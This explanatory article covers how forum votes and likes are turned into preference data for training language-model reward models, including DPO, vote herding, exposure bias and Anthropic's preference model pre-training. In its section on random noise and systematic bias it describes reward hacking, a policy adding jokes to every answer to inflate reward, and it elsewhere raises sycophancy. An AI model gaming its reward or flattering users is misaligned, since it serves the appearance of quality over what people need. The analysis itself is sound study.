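# Social media votes and likes as a substitute for human preference annotation in training language models

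## How votes become training data for a language model

Developers use votes, likes and similar reactions on online platforms as one source of data for teaching a language model what people prefer. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it fluent, but not yet good at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at this stage. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

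Part of that further training uses comparisons. A person, usually a paid worker with a set of guidelines, reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards answers like the preferred ones. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Readers of Reddit, Stack Exchange and similar sites have voted answers up and down for years without being hired to do so, and the sites display a vote score, the up-votes minus the down-votes. Several research groups and companies have tried to use these votes in place of paid judgements or alongside them.

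### Guided annotation

In guided annotation, a developer recruits people to label their preferences among model outputs, following written instructions. According to Lambert, the developer contracts with a data vendor, and the two agree on a long document that sets out priorities and difficult cases. An annotator then sees a prompt with two or more answers and picks the best, sometimes using an eight-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly discard the degree of preference and keep only which answer was preferred. This produces a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt, with one labelled better.

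Paid annotation is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs about $500,000, and it might run for six weeks with a delivery each week. The early batches are mostly for calibration, and the developer throws out more of them than of later ones. If all goes well, the data visibly improve the model by the fourth or fifth week. Buyers who want mathematicians or programmers have to book them weeks ahead. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of these labels probably never reach a final model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, add that most researchers can't afford to hire annotators, and that collecting new labels each time the model changes takes too long.

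Paid human labels are also noisy. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, put the agreement between people and the models that learn from these labels at roughly 60 to 75 per cent. Votes therefore only have to match, or usefully add to, a noisy standard. They also compete with labels produced by other language models. Lambert reports that academic studies find those comparable to human labels, though the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

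### The reward model

A language model in training produces far more responses than annotators could read, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to rate responses in the annotators' place. The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and a response into one number, which is higher for responses that people would prefer.

The standard recipe comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let $r_{good}$ and $r_{bad}$ be the scores of the better and the worse response. The probability that a person prefers the better one is then

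$$P = \sigma(r_{good} - r_{bad}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, a formula that *HPS* (2025) sets out for a whole dataset:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{good} - r_{bad})$$

If the reward model gives the better response a score of 1.2 and the worse one 0.2, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and the training step would change the model's parameters much more. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. The formula does not depend on where the label came from, so a developer can replace a pair of annotated responses with a pair of forum answers.

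### From reward to behaviour

The model being trained is called the policy. In the classical method, the policy writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Without a constraint, this tends to fail, because the reward model only approximates human preference and the policy can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\pi_{ref}$. In the formulation given in *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024), the policy $\pi$ maximises the average of $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi_{ref}$. That divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{ref}(y|x))$ over the policy's own responses. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that scores 2.0 but has become 148 times as probable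 as it was under the starting model contributes $2.0 - 0.1 \times \log(148)$, or about 1.5.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a reward model. If a policy is optimal under the penalised objective, the reward it maximises can be recovered from its probabilities. That reward is $\beta \log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{ref}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Substituting this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a training rule for the policy itself. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the policy doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, with $\beta$ again at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. As *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, the rule rewards only the relative margin, so the better response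 need not become more probable than it was. DPO suits people with many old vote pairs and little computing power. However, it treats every label as correct, and Cho and colleagues note that it keeps widening the margin between the two responses without limit.

### Three conversions

Votes do not arrive as preference pairs. Take an invented thread in which one question has drawn three answers.

| Answer | Points | Time of posting | Accepted by the asker |
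|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 9:00 | no |
| B | 45 | 10:30 | yes |
| C | 200 | 12:00 | no |

The most common method ranks the answers by score and turns the ranking into the pairs C over A, C over B, and A over B. Developers can use these pairs directly with the Bradley–Terry loss or DPO, but the pairs leave out a lot of information. C's 80-point lead over A counts the same as its 155-point lead over B, and the asker's acceptance of B is lost unless the developer adds it to the score, as one rule for Stack Exchange answers does. A's win over B is doubtful because A had ninety more minutes to collect votes. C's wins are harder to attribute to timing because it was posted last. For the same reason, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a collection of Reddit comments, only includes pairs in which the higher-scoring comment was posted later. Vote scores also depend on things other than quality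 and timing.

A developer can instead set a score threshold and label each answer as a pass or a fail. With a threshold of 100 points, A and C pass and B fails. This method doesn't compare answers, so it can use threads with a single reply. Some training methods are designed for such labels. Lambert mentions Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which uses single responses marked good or bad. The labels are crude, however, because A and C are treated as equal, while answers with 99 and 101 points get opposite labels.

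The remaining option keeps the pairs but uses the vote counts to decide how much each one should weigh. Cho and colleagues replace the certain label "C is better" with a probability,

$$p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two vote counts and $c$, which they set to 1, keeps small counts from producing extreme values. Two votes against none give 0.75 rather than 1. In the invented thread C beats A with probability 0.62, A beats B with 0.72 and C beats B with 0.81. Training then aims at a finite gap in reward, about 0.5 for C over A and 1.5 for C over B, instead of an ever wider one.

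Cho and colleagues tested this on Reddit votes, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. When they trained LLaMA 7B, a small, older model, with plain DPO and tested it on general prompts from outside Reddit, it won only 33 per cent of comparisons against the model it started from. The weighted version won 55 per cent. A cruder method, which treats every label as having the same 0.3 probability of being wrong, won 52 per cent, so most of the gain on this model came from allowing for wrong labels rather than from using the vote counts. With Pythia 2.8B, the other model tested, the weighted version led DPO by about one point, which is within the margin of error.

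The formula is also an odd fit for Reddit votes because it treats 200 and 120 as votes in a choice between C and A, when no reader had to choose between them. A Reddit score is up-votes minus down-votes, so B's 45 points could be 45 up-votes and no down-votes, or 445 up-votes and 400 down-votes.

### Early history, 2020 to 2022

Researchers were using votes to score dialogue before ChatGPT. In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020), Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research built DialogRPT, a set of models that rank possible replies in a conversation by the feedback they would get on Reddit. They complained that dialogue systems of the time produced bland replies and that no single annotator could say how engaging a reply was. They trained the models on 133 million pairs of replies from 2011 and 2012. About 40 million pairs compared vote scores,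 and others compared how many replies a comment drew or how long the conversation continued after it.

Because raw scores mislead, the researchers paired only replies to the same comment that were posted within an hour of each other and whose feedback differed by a minimum amount. They never treated a reply with more down-votes than up-votes as the better one. The invented thread would yield no pairs under the one-hour rule. They trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss, written in different notation. On unseen pairs from 2013, the model picked the reply with the higher vote score 68 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a guess based on length alone.

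DialogRPT ranked finished replies, and Gao and colleagues left training a policy to future work. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) came closer to training one in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. Their method learns from a fixed dataset, here 4 million Reddit comments, to estimate the reward that will follow from each possible next word, then uses the estimates to adjust an ordinary language model's choices. A comment received a reward of +10 if its votes were positive and 0 if they were negative. They ran one version on the real votes and another on the predictions of a small classifier. They used two values instead of the actual count because subreddits, Reddit's topical communities, differ drastically in size, and 50 points can be a high score in one and an ordinary score in another. The sign of the score can be compared across subreddits,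 but using only the sign gives A, B and C the same reward of +10.

The model trained on real votes averaged 9.83 out of 10, against 4.87 for ordinary training on the same comments. But these scores came from a classifier that predicted votes, so they show that the model had learned to write comments that the classifier scored highly. Snell and colleagues found that human raters could not check the classifier, because they had no feel for what a given subreddit would like and many comments were as short as "Yes" or "Thank you". A separate toxicity filter rated the model's comments as more toxic, with an average of −5, its score for moderately toxic text, against −3.5 for ordinary training.

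### What the votes replace, and what they are votes on

Later projects use votes in three ways. Some replace annotation entirely, so every preference label comes from a platform. Others train a reward model on many vote pairs and then on a small annotated set, a procedure called preference model pre-training. The rest supplement annotation with votes, using both kinds of label in the same system. In DialogRPT, an early example of this mixture, Gao and colleagues asked five judges about each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and used the verdicts to set the balance between votes and other kinds of feedback. Only the first approach removes annotators from training, so a claim that votes "save annotation" is hard to judge without knowing how many annotated pairs the developer still bought.

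Whose text people voted on matters just as much. Forum users vote on what other people wrote, while chatbot users react to the model's own replies, with a thumbs-up or by choosing between two versions. Both are engagement signals, meaning recorded actions that a developer reads as approval or interest, but they train a reward model on different kinds of text. During policy training, the reward model has to score machine-written text, which changes as the policy changes. A reward model trained only on forum answers therefore has to score text unlike anything in its training data.

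Gao and colleagues found that their vote model could tell a real reply from a random comment taken from elsewhere on Reddit only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. This was probably because both replies in every training pair were on topic, so relevance never separated winner from loser. On machine-written replies, a combination of their vote and reply-count models agreed with human judges in 63 per cent of cases. When they added a model that estimated whether a person could have written the reply, agreement rose to 79 per cent. *Proto* (2021), a later conversational system, used only the human-likeness model and left out the vote model. Current language models rarely wander off topic as the systems of 2020 did, so the size of the gap is out of date, but its cause remains because a reward model still learns only the distinctions that its training pairs contain.

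Reactions to a model's own replies avoid that mismatch, but a developer can collect them only once it has a product with users, and a thumbs-up on a single reply doesn't compare it with another. The person who clicks is also usually the person who wrote the prompt. Lambert passes on a question from the researcher John Schulman that applies here, which is whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy, where a model learns to agree and flatter at the expense of accuracy.

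## What a vote count measures besides quality

A developer who turns votes into preference pairs assumes that the higher-scoring answer is better. Readers reward quality, but they also respond to an answer's existing score, and they can only vote on what they see. Most readers rarely vote. A reward model receives only the text and a label, so it can't separate these influences.

### Votes that attract votes

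A good comment would attract up-votes early and late even if readers didn't copy one another, so a high score doesn't prove that they do. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, avoided this problem by giving comments a first vote at random. Over five months they followed 101,281 comments on a news site that they could not name for legal reasons but that worked much like Reddit. According to a press report carried by Observatório da Imprensa, they gave 4,049 comments an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote as soon as they were posted, and left a control group alone.

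In the experiment, a fake up-vote on a comment made the next reader 32 per cent more likely to up-vote it, but didn't change the chance of a down-vote. If 5 readers in 100 would normally have up-voted a comment, between 6 and 7 did so after the fake one. Comments given a fake up-vote finished with scores 25 per cent higher on average than those in the control group.

A planted down-vote attracted more down-votes, but it also prompted other readers to up-vote the comment, apparently to correct the score. On average the two reactions cancelled out. At least on this site, an undeserved early up-vote therefore distorts the final score more than an undeserved early down-vote. Duncan Watts, a researcher on social influence who was not part of the team, told MIT News that the difference might reflect a generally positive culture in the site's comment threads.

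The planted votes could have worked by attracting different voters or by changing voters' opinions. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that they attracted different voters. The same groups of users up-voted at a different rate, so a change of opinion explains at least part of the effect. This means 200 up-votes in training data are not 200 independent judgements. For example, the weighting method of Cho and colleagues moves further from an even split as lopsided votes accumulate, and some of that extra confidence may come from readers following each other.

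A 25 per cent advantage can reverse the ranking of two comments with similar scores. A comment that would have finished with 40 points finishes with 50 and beats one with 45. The same advantage can't reverse a wide gap, such as 200 points against 120, so developers can avoid some of these errors by discarding pairs with similar scores, as Gao and colleagues did for DialogRPT.

Muchnik and colleagues found herding on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". Votes on programming answers may be less affected by herding than votes on political arguments, although one site is weak evidence for that. Where herding occurs, it also gives people a reason to cheat. Aral warned that marketers and political operatives could profit from a few purchased votes, and *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) is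 mainly about malicious voting on social news sites.

### Time and exposure

An early comment has more time to pick up its first few up-votes, and on a site that sorts by score, those up-votes move it to where more people will read it. The experiment by Muchnik and colleagues suggests that early comments could gain this way, but it doesn't measure how much they gain, because it varied the first vote and not the time of posting. The first votes may come from very few people. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for selecting community posts, notes that Reddit finds promising posts through a small number of users who browse its feed of new submissions.

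Recommendation algorithms strengthen the link between votes and visibility. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, measured how much Twitter's algorithm raised or lowered the visibility of tweets published in early 2023. Tweets with no likes had an amplification of −88 per cent, where zero means that the algorithm made no difference. The figure for tweets with no quotes was −39 per cent. This is a correlation, and the causation probably runs both ways, since an algorithm that favours liked tweets also gives them more chances to collect likes.

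DialogRPT's one-hour window and the timestamp rule of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset deal with part of this problem by restricting which comments a developer may compare, but neither shows how many people saw each comment. Suppose one post gets 50 likes from 1,000 views and another gets 80 likes from 10,000. The first has a like rate of 5 per cent and the second 0.8 per cent, but a developer who has only the raw counts will label the second as better.

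View counts are often missing from public data. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media* studied posts by members of the US Congress from 2007 to 2019, but could not separate what people engaged with from what they saw, because Twitter released view counts only after the data was collected. Even view counts would not fully solve the problem, because an algorithm may have shown each post to the people most likely to enjoy it.

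Almost all platforms let users express approval, but few allow explicit disapproval, and YouTube has hidden its dislike count (Dolan, 2026, *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?*). If 1,000 people see a reply and 50 like it, the other 950 might have found it acceptable, dull or offensive. A developer who treats a missing like as a rejection counts all of these reactions as the same. Reddit has downvotes, but its vote score doesn't show them separately.

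### Who votes

He and colleagues trained their system on Reddit votes linked to individual accounts, information that the ordinary vote score does not include. Their sample contained 1,966,122 votes on 518,798 posts in popular communities covering politics, jokes, science, gender and teenage life. Up-votes made up 74 per cent of the total. The most active 10 per cent of users cast 86 per cent of all votes, or about 55 times as many per person, on average, as the other 90 per cent.

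These users had chosen to make their votes public, through a setting that is harder to find in Reddit's newer design. They may well be more active or more opinionated than other voters, so the figures don't necessarily describe Reddit as a whole. Their votes were on posts, whereas the reward models in this field are mostly trained on comments and answers.

The result of a vote can depend heavily on who votes. He et al. built alternative versions of r/teenagers, a subreddit for adolescents, by predicting which posts different groups of its users would upvote. The feed based on users also active in r/Feminism looked very different from the one based on users also active in r/MensRights. Across the dataset, their model predicted individual votes with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for the majority vote. A post's score is therefore a fairly poor guide to what any one member thinks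 of it, and a reward model trained on scores learns the tastes of whoever votes most. Some developers correct for raters' viewpoints before training, but this requires knowing who cast each vote.

Votes also influence what people write. Dolan describes a study by Deolankar, Fong and Sriram that followed 17,525 Reddit users for 61 days. Users who get down-voted may simply post more than others, so the researchers compared equal drops in karma, the running total of votes that Reddit displays for each user. A drop from 101 to 99, for example, is more noticeable than one from 102 to 100. After a noticeable drop, users posted more until their karma had recovered. When an intensely worded comment fell below zero, its writer also tended to use milder language the next time the topic came up. The answers in a vote dataset therefore come partly from people who have already adapted to the voters.

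### Reacting to something and wanting it

Even without the distortions of herding and exposure, a reaction may not mean approval. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) tested this on Twitter. At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet.

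Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The chronological tweets served as a baseline that already reflected the user's choice of whom to follow. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

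In a study by Milli and colleagues, Twitter's ranking algorithm favoured emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Participants said that reading them made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked. Yet Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the tweets that participants said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more material that agreed with the reader's existing views, so asking people directly may introduce its own bias.

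This result does not apply unchanged to up-votes, because the algorithm learned from many kinds of behaviour, some closer to approval than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, separated these kinds of behaviour. They asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. They then correlated each user's ranking of values with the values that the algorithm amplified. The average correlation was −0.15, so the algorithm tended slightly to promote posts expressing values that users cared less about.

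Users' own likes and reposts went the other way.

| Action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People seem to like and repost what they agree with, but they often reply to argue. X reportedly gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, which could explain why the feed drifts away from users' values. Epstein and colleagues say this mechanism still needs a causal test. The engagement dataset is also small, with 961 actions by 149 people.

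For training language models, this suggests that likes are a safer signal than reply counts, which DialogRPT also used. However, public vote data consist of totals across users, and Epstein and colleagues found that a post's total likes and reposts across the platform matched a user's values less well than that user's own likes and reposts did.

### How guided annotation compares

Paid annotators disagree too. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 76 per cent for a well-known set of summary comparisons and 73 per cent for the judgements behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. If every pair had one correct answer and annotators made independent mistakes, agreement of 73 per cent would mean that each annotator was right roughly 84 per cent of the time, though both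 assumptions are generous.

Instructions can make annotators consider qualities that a forum reader may ignore. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes Nvidia's procedure. Each annotator read a prompt and two responses, then rated both responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before choosing the better one, saying how much better it was and writing a justification. Annotators could not declare a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look closely at small differences, but they could reject both responses as invalid. A Reddit user, by contrast, can up-vote a confident or funny answer without checking it or reading the others. The section on KARMA, a model trained on predicted Reddit votes, discusses how this can affect truthfulness.

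Three to five annotators judged most tasks. Their raw agreement was a moderate 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers set aside outlying judgements, then removed tasks on which annotators were far apart or their preferences averaged roughly zero. Removing disagreements necessarily raises agreement, which explains some of the increase, but it also leaves cleaner pairs for training. A developer can filter this way only after paying several people to judge the same task. The final dataset had just 7,118 pairs.

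Developers can also ask annotators to judge safety, which forum voters have no particular reason to consider. Shen and colleagues compared four preference datasets on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two responses. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, gave the best results on safety questions at every sample size they tried, and more data from the other datasets did not close the gap.

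Paying annotators does not guarantee good labels, however. Wang and colleagues report that large reward models trained on three earlier datasets, including Anthropic's human-labelled HH-RLHF, scored no more than 60 per cent on RewardBench's hardest chat questions, where guessing would score 50. A model trained on HelpSteer2, the ratings dataset to which they added preferences, scored over 80.

### Do annotators have preferences?

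A more basic objection is that annotators may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base this argument on decades of survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many had no settled opinion and replied anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind and carry at least some information.

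In two datasets where people rated prompts or responses on a 100-point scale, the same annotator's scores for closely similar material differed by at least 15 points in many pairs. This happened in 20 per cent of pairs in PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, and 36 per cent in PluriHarms, which contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. One person in PRISM rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. One person in PluriHarms gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different words.

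Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and classified 57 per cent as non-attitudes. They had selected these cases for inconsistency, so the figure doesn't mean that most annotations are non-attitudes. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. A greeting is an extreme example of a text that gives people little to judge. Most of the data they used are also single ratings, which may be harder to give consistently than a choice between two responses.

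In one respect, the objection applies more strongly to guided annotation than to voting, because an annotator has to give an answer, while a forum reader with no opinion can scroll past. Wang and colleagues forced a choice to make annotators look closely, but this could also create preferences that the annotators did not have before. Voting avoids this by letting people abstain, but then the labels come only from people who felt strongly enough to click, or who click on everything.

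### Random noise and systematic bias

Both sources of labels contain errors, so the useful comparison is between the kinds of error. Suppose that 80 per cent of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and that a fault in data collection reverses 30 per cent of the labels at random. The share of labels in favour of A becomes

$$0.80 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.62$$

A still wins. More generally, if a fraction $f$ of labels flips, a true preference $p$ turns into an observed preference $p'$ with

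$$p' - 0.5 = (1 - 2f)(p - 0.5)$$

The flips shrink the preference towards an even split but can't reverse it unless more than half of the labels are wrong. The developer does need more data, because putting the preference two standard errors from an even split now takes about 70 labels instead of about 11. With millions of free votes available, the noisier labels are often still worth using.

Shen and colleagues tested this by reversing 30 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, the LMSYS Arena data (users' choices between two chatbots' replies) and UltraFeedback (labels from a language model). None of these datasets uses forum vote counts. Reward models of four kinds, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, kept 79 to 95 per cent of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies.

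The result is a little weaker than it sounds, because guessing is already right 50 per cent of the time. If a model's best accuracy was 70 per cent, keeping 79 per cent of that leaves an accuracy of about 55 per cent. The 79 per cent figure was the lowest and came from a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. Most of the other results were above 90 per cent.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, using HelpSteer2 and an 8-billion-parameter model. They replaced labels with random values from a seven-point scale (−3 to +3) instead of reversing them. A random label favours the wrong response three times in seven, so replacing half of the labels makes only about 23 per cent of all non-tied labels wrong.

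| Labels replaced at random | Verdicts pointing the wrong way, ties aside | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | about 11% | 0.804 |
| 50% | about 23% | 0.757 |
| 75% | about 36% | 0.722 |
| 100% | about 50% | 0.532 |

The model still learned something when three quarters of its labels were random. Afsharrad and colleagues also tested what they call systematic shift noise, which hardly affected the results. This noise moved each chosen label one step up or down with equal probability, so it did not favour any kind of response. The result therefore does not show that reward models can cope with a consistent bias.

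Collecting more votes does not correct a consistent bias. Suppose that a serious answer deserves a reward 1.0 higher than its rival, but the rival contains a joke and voters treat jokes as worth an extra 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the serious answer then wins with probability $\sigma(1.0 - 1.5)$, or about 0.38. A billion votes would give a more precise estimate of 0.38 than a thousand would, but the reward model would still include the bonus for jokes. The policy can then raise its reward by adding a joke to every answer, including answers to people who wanted a diagnosis or a tax rule. This is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward in ways that don't serve its purpose.

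A distortion in votes cancels out only if it doesn't correlate with anything in the text. A lucky first up-vote is unrelated to a comment's content, so over many pairs it mostly adds random noise. If early voters prefer jokes, though, herding magnifies that preference. A reward model given only text has no access to posting time, but quick replies may tend to be short, and the model could learn to reward shortness. The tastes of the most active voters don't cancel out, because the same people vote in many threads.

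Guided annotation has systematic biases as well. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators rated prompts as about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would produce a better reward model. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators favoured the second response in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Developers have some control over biases in guided annotation. Wang and colleagues were able to train one type of reward model on each pair in both orders, and a developer who suspects a problem with the guidelines can rewrite them and ask again. A developer using old forum votes can only filter or reweight them.

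## Anthropic's pre-training on public votes and the annotation it saved

Much of what a reward model learns from annotated pairs is fairly general, for example that an answer should address the question. Paying annotators to teach such lessons is expensive, and public websites already hold millions of examples. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic therefore tested preference model pre-training, an extra stage of training on public data before the model trains on a small specialised dataset.

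### Three stages

Askell and colleagues started with seven language models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, that had already learned to predict text. They turned each one into a reward model and trained it on millions of public pairs. Then they fine-tuned it on a much smaller dataset for the target task, typically thousands to tens of thousands of pairs.

| Source of public pairs | Training pairs | Which text counted as better |
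|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 5.8 million | The answer with the higher score, from up-votes and acceptance |
| Reddit | 1.1 million | The comment with more up-votes |
| Wikipedia | 1.4 million | The passage after an editor had reverted suspected vandalism |

The Wikipedia pairs involve no votes. Most experiments used a mixture of the three sources, about 70 per cent of it from Stack Exchange.

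The two texts in each Reddit pair had the same post and earlier comments, and differed only in the last comment. The researchers took the pairs from about 50 subreddits that they believed had the best data, such as r/AskHistorians and r/explainlikeimfive, and removed bots and deleted comments. They left out r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's conduct, because it overlapped with one of their tests. They therefore judged the quality of whole communities rather than single comments. Their rules for Reddit and Stack Exchange ignore the time of posting, which Gao and colleagues had controlled for in DialogRPT a year earlier.

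### The Stack Exchange score

For an answer with $u$ up-votes, the score was

$$s = \text{round}(\log_2(1 + u)) + a$$

where $a$ is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with a negative count scored −1. Applied to the invented thread from the first section, with points standing in for up-votes, the rule gives:

| Answer | Points | $\log_2(1+u)$ | Rounded | Accepted | Score |
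|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6.92 | 7 | no | 7 |
| B | 45 | 5.52 | 6 | yes | 7 |
| C | 200 | 7.65 | 8 | no | 8 |

A's 75-point lead over B disappears. One step on a base-2 logarithmic scale is a doubling, so the asker's acceptance raises an answer's score about as much as doubling its votes would. Askell and colleagues only paired answers with different scores, so this thread could produce pairs ranking C over A or C over B, but no pair comparing A and B.

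The scale separates small vote counts more finely than large ones. An answer with 5 up-votes scores higher than one with 4, while every unaccepted answer with 90 to 180 up-votes gets a 7. This should remove some of the herding described earlier. On the news site that Muchnik and colleagues studied, a lucky first vote raised the final count by 25 per cent. An increase of that size adds only 0.32 to the logarithm of a large count, and rounding would hide the change about two times in three.

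### What the extra stage gained

Askell and colleagues fine-tuned each model on seven datasets, with and without the public stage, and compared accuracy. For Learn to Summarize, trained workers had ranked pairs of summaries, the usual kind of guided annotation. In HellaSwag, the model must pick the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five datasets, from a collection called Ethics, cover judgments such as whether an action is morally acceptable or which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

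With 500 fine-tuning pairs, pre-training on the mixture clearly improved average accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters. Smaller models did not appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the improvement was clearest below about 10,000 pairs, but final accuracy was often higher too.

It makes sense that the gain shrinks. A model can't learn much about what makes one text better than another from a few hundred pairs, so the public data helps a lot. With several thousand, it can learn some of the same things from the pairs themselves.

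The size threshold is harder to apply to current models. It describes models from 2021, and a model with 1 billion parameters today has usually learned from far more text than the 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that Anthropic used. Size still seemed to matter in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study of the same idea by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. (This Wang is not the lead author of HelpSteer2-Preference.) The researchers trained models on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve on any test with objectively correct answers, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. The savings claimed for LLUMI, a small model covered later, would be an exception.

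### Reading a saving off the curves

The accuracy gained from pre-training on public votes is a different measure from the annotation it saves. Suppose we plot accuracy against the number of annotated pairs, with one curve for reward models that had this pre-training and another for those that didn't. The vertical distance between the curves is the gain in accuracy for the same number of pairs. The horizontal distance is the annotation saved, meaning how many more pairs a model without the pre-training needs to reach the same accuracy.

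No single ratio describes how much annotation the public stage saves, because the ratio changes with the score being matched. In an invented example, a model with the public stage reaches 68 per cent after 500 annotated pairs, and a model without it needs 2,000. That is four times as many, and a saving of 1,500 pairs. To reach 74 per cent, the model with the public stage needs 5,000 pairs and the other needs 6,000, so the ratio is 1.2 and the saving is 1,000 pairs. A large ratio at the low end can amount to a small number of pairs saved.

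Askell and colleagues conclude that the public stage significantly improves sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from each example. They don't report a ratio, and their averaged results shouldn't be used to derive one because they combine seven tasks with different learning curves. Where the public stage raises the final accuracy, no amount of extra annotation would let a model without that stage catch up, so the ratio has no finite value. Of the seven tasks, only Learn to Summarize resembles the annotation that a chatbot developer would buy. The experiment is good evidence that public data can save some annotation, particularly for large models with little annotated data, but it doesn't establish what fraction votes save.

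### How much of the gain came from votes

Askell and colleagues also pre-trained on each of the three sources separately, and each one improved sample efficiency. The Wikipedia pairs involve no votes, so a model can get at least some of the benefit without them.

In another experiment, the researchers used votes only to choose the winning Reddit comments. They trained a language model to imitate those comments, then replaced each losing comment with one the model wrote. The new pairs transferred much better than the original ones to HellaSwag and somewhat better to summaries, with mixed results on Ethics. The researchers suspected this was because HellaSwag and the summaries contain machine-written text. They also noted that a developer could build such pairs from any good human writing, with or without votes. DialogRPT had similarly benefited from its human-likeness model.

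The models benefited from the comparisons, not simply from training on more text. When Askell and colleagues trained models on the better texts as ordinary text, without comparisons, those models did about as well as models that skipped the extra stage. The comparisons could come from votes, reverted edits or a weaker writer.

Votes can still be useful, but their value varies by forum. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several forums, with no annotated data in the preference training, and got very different results across forums.

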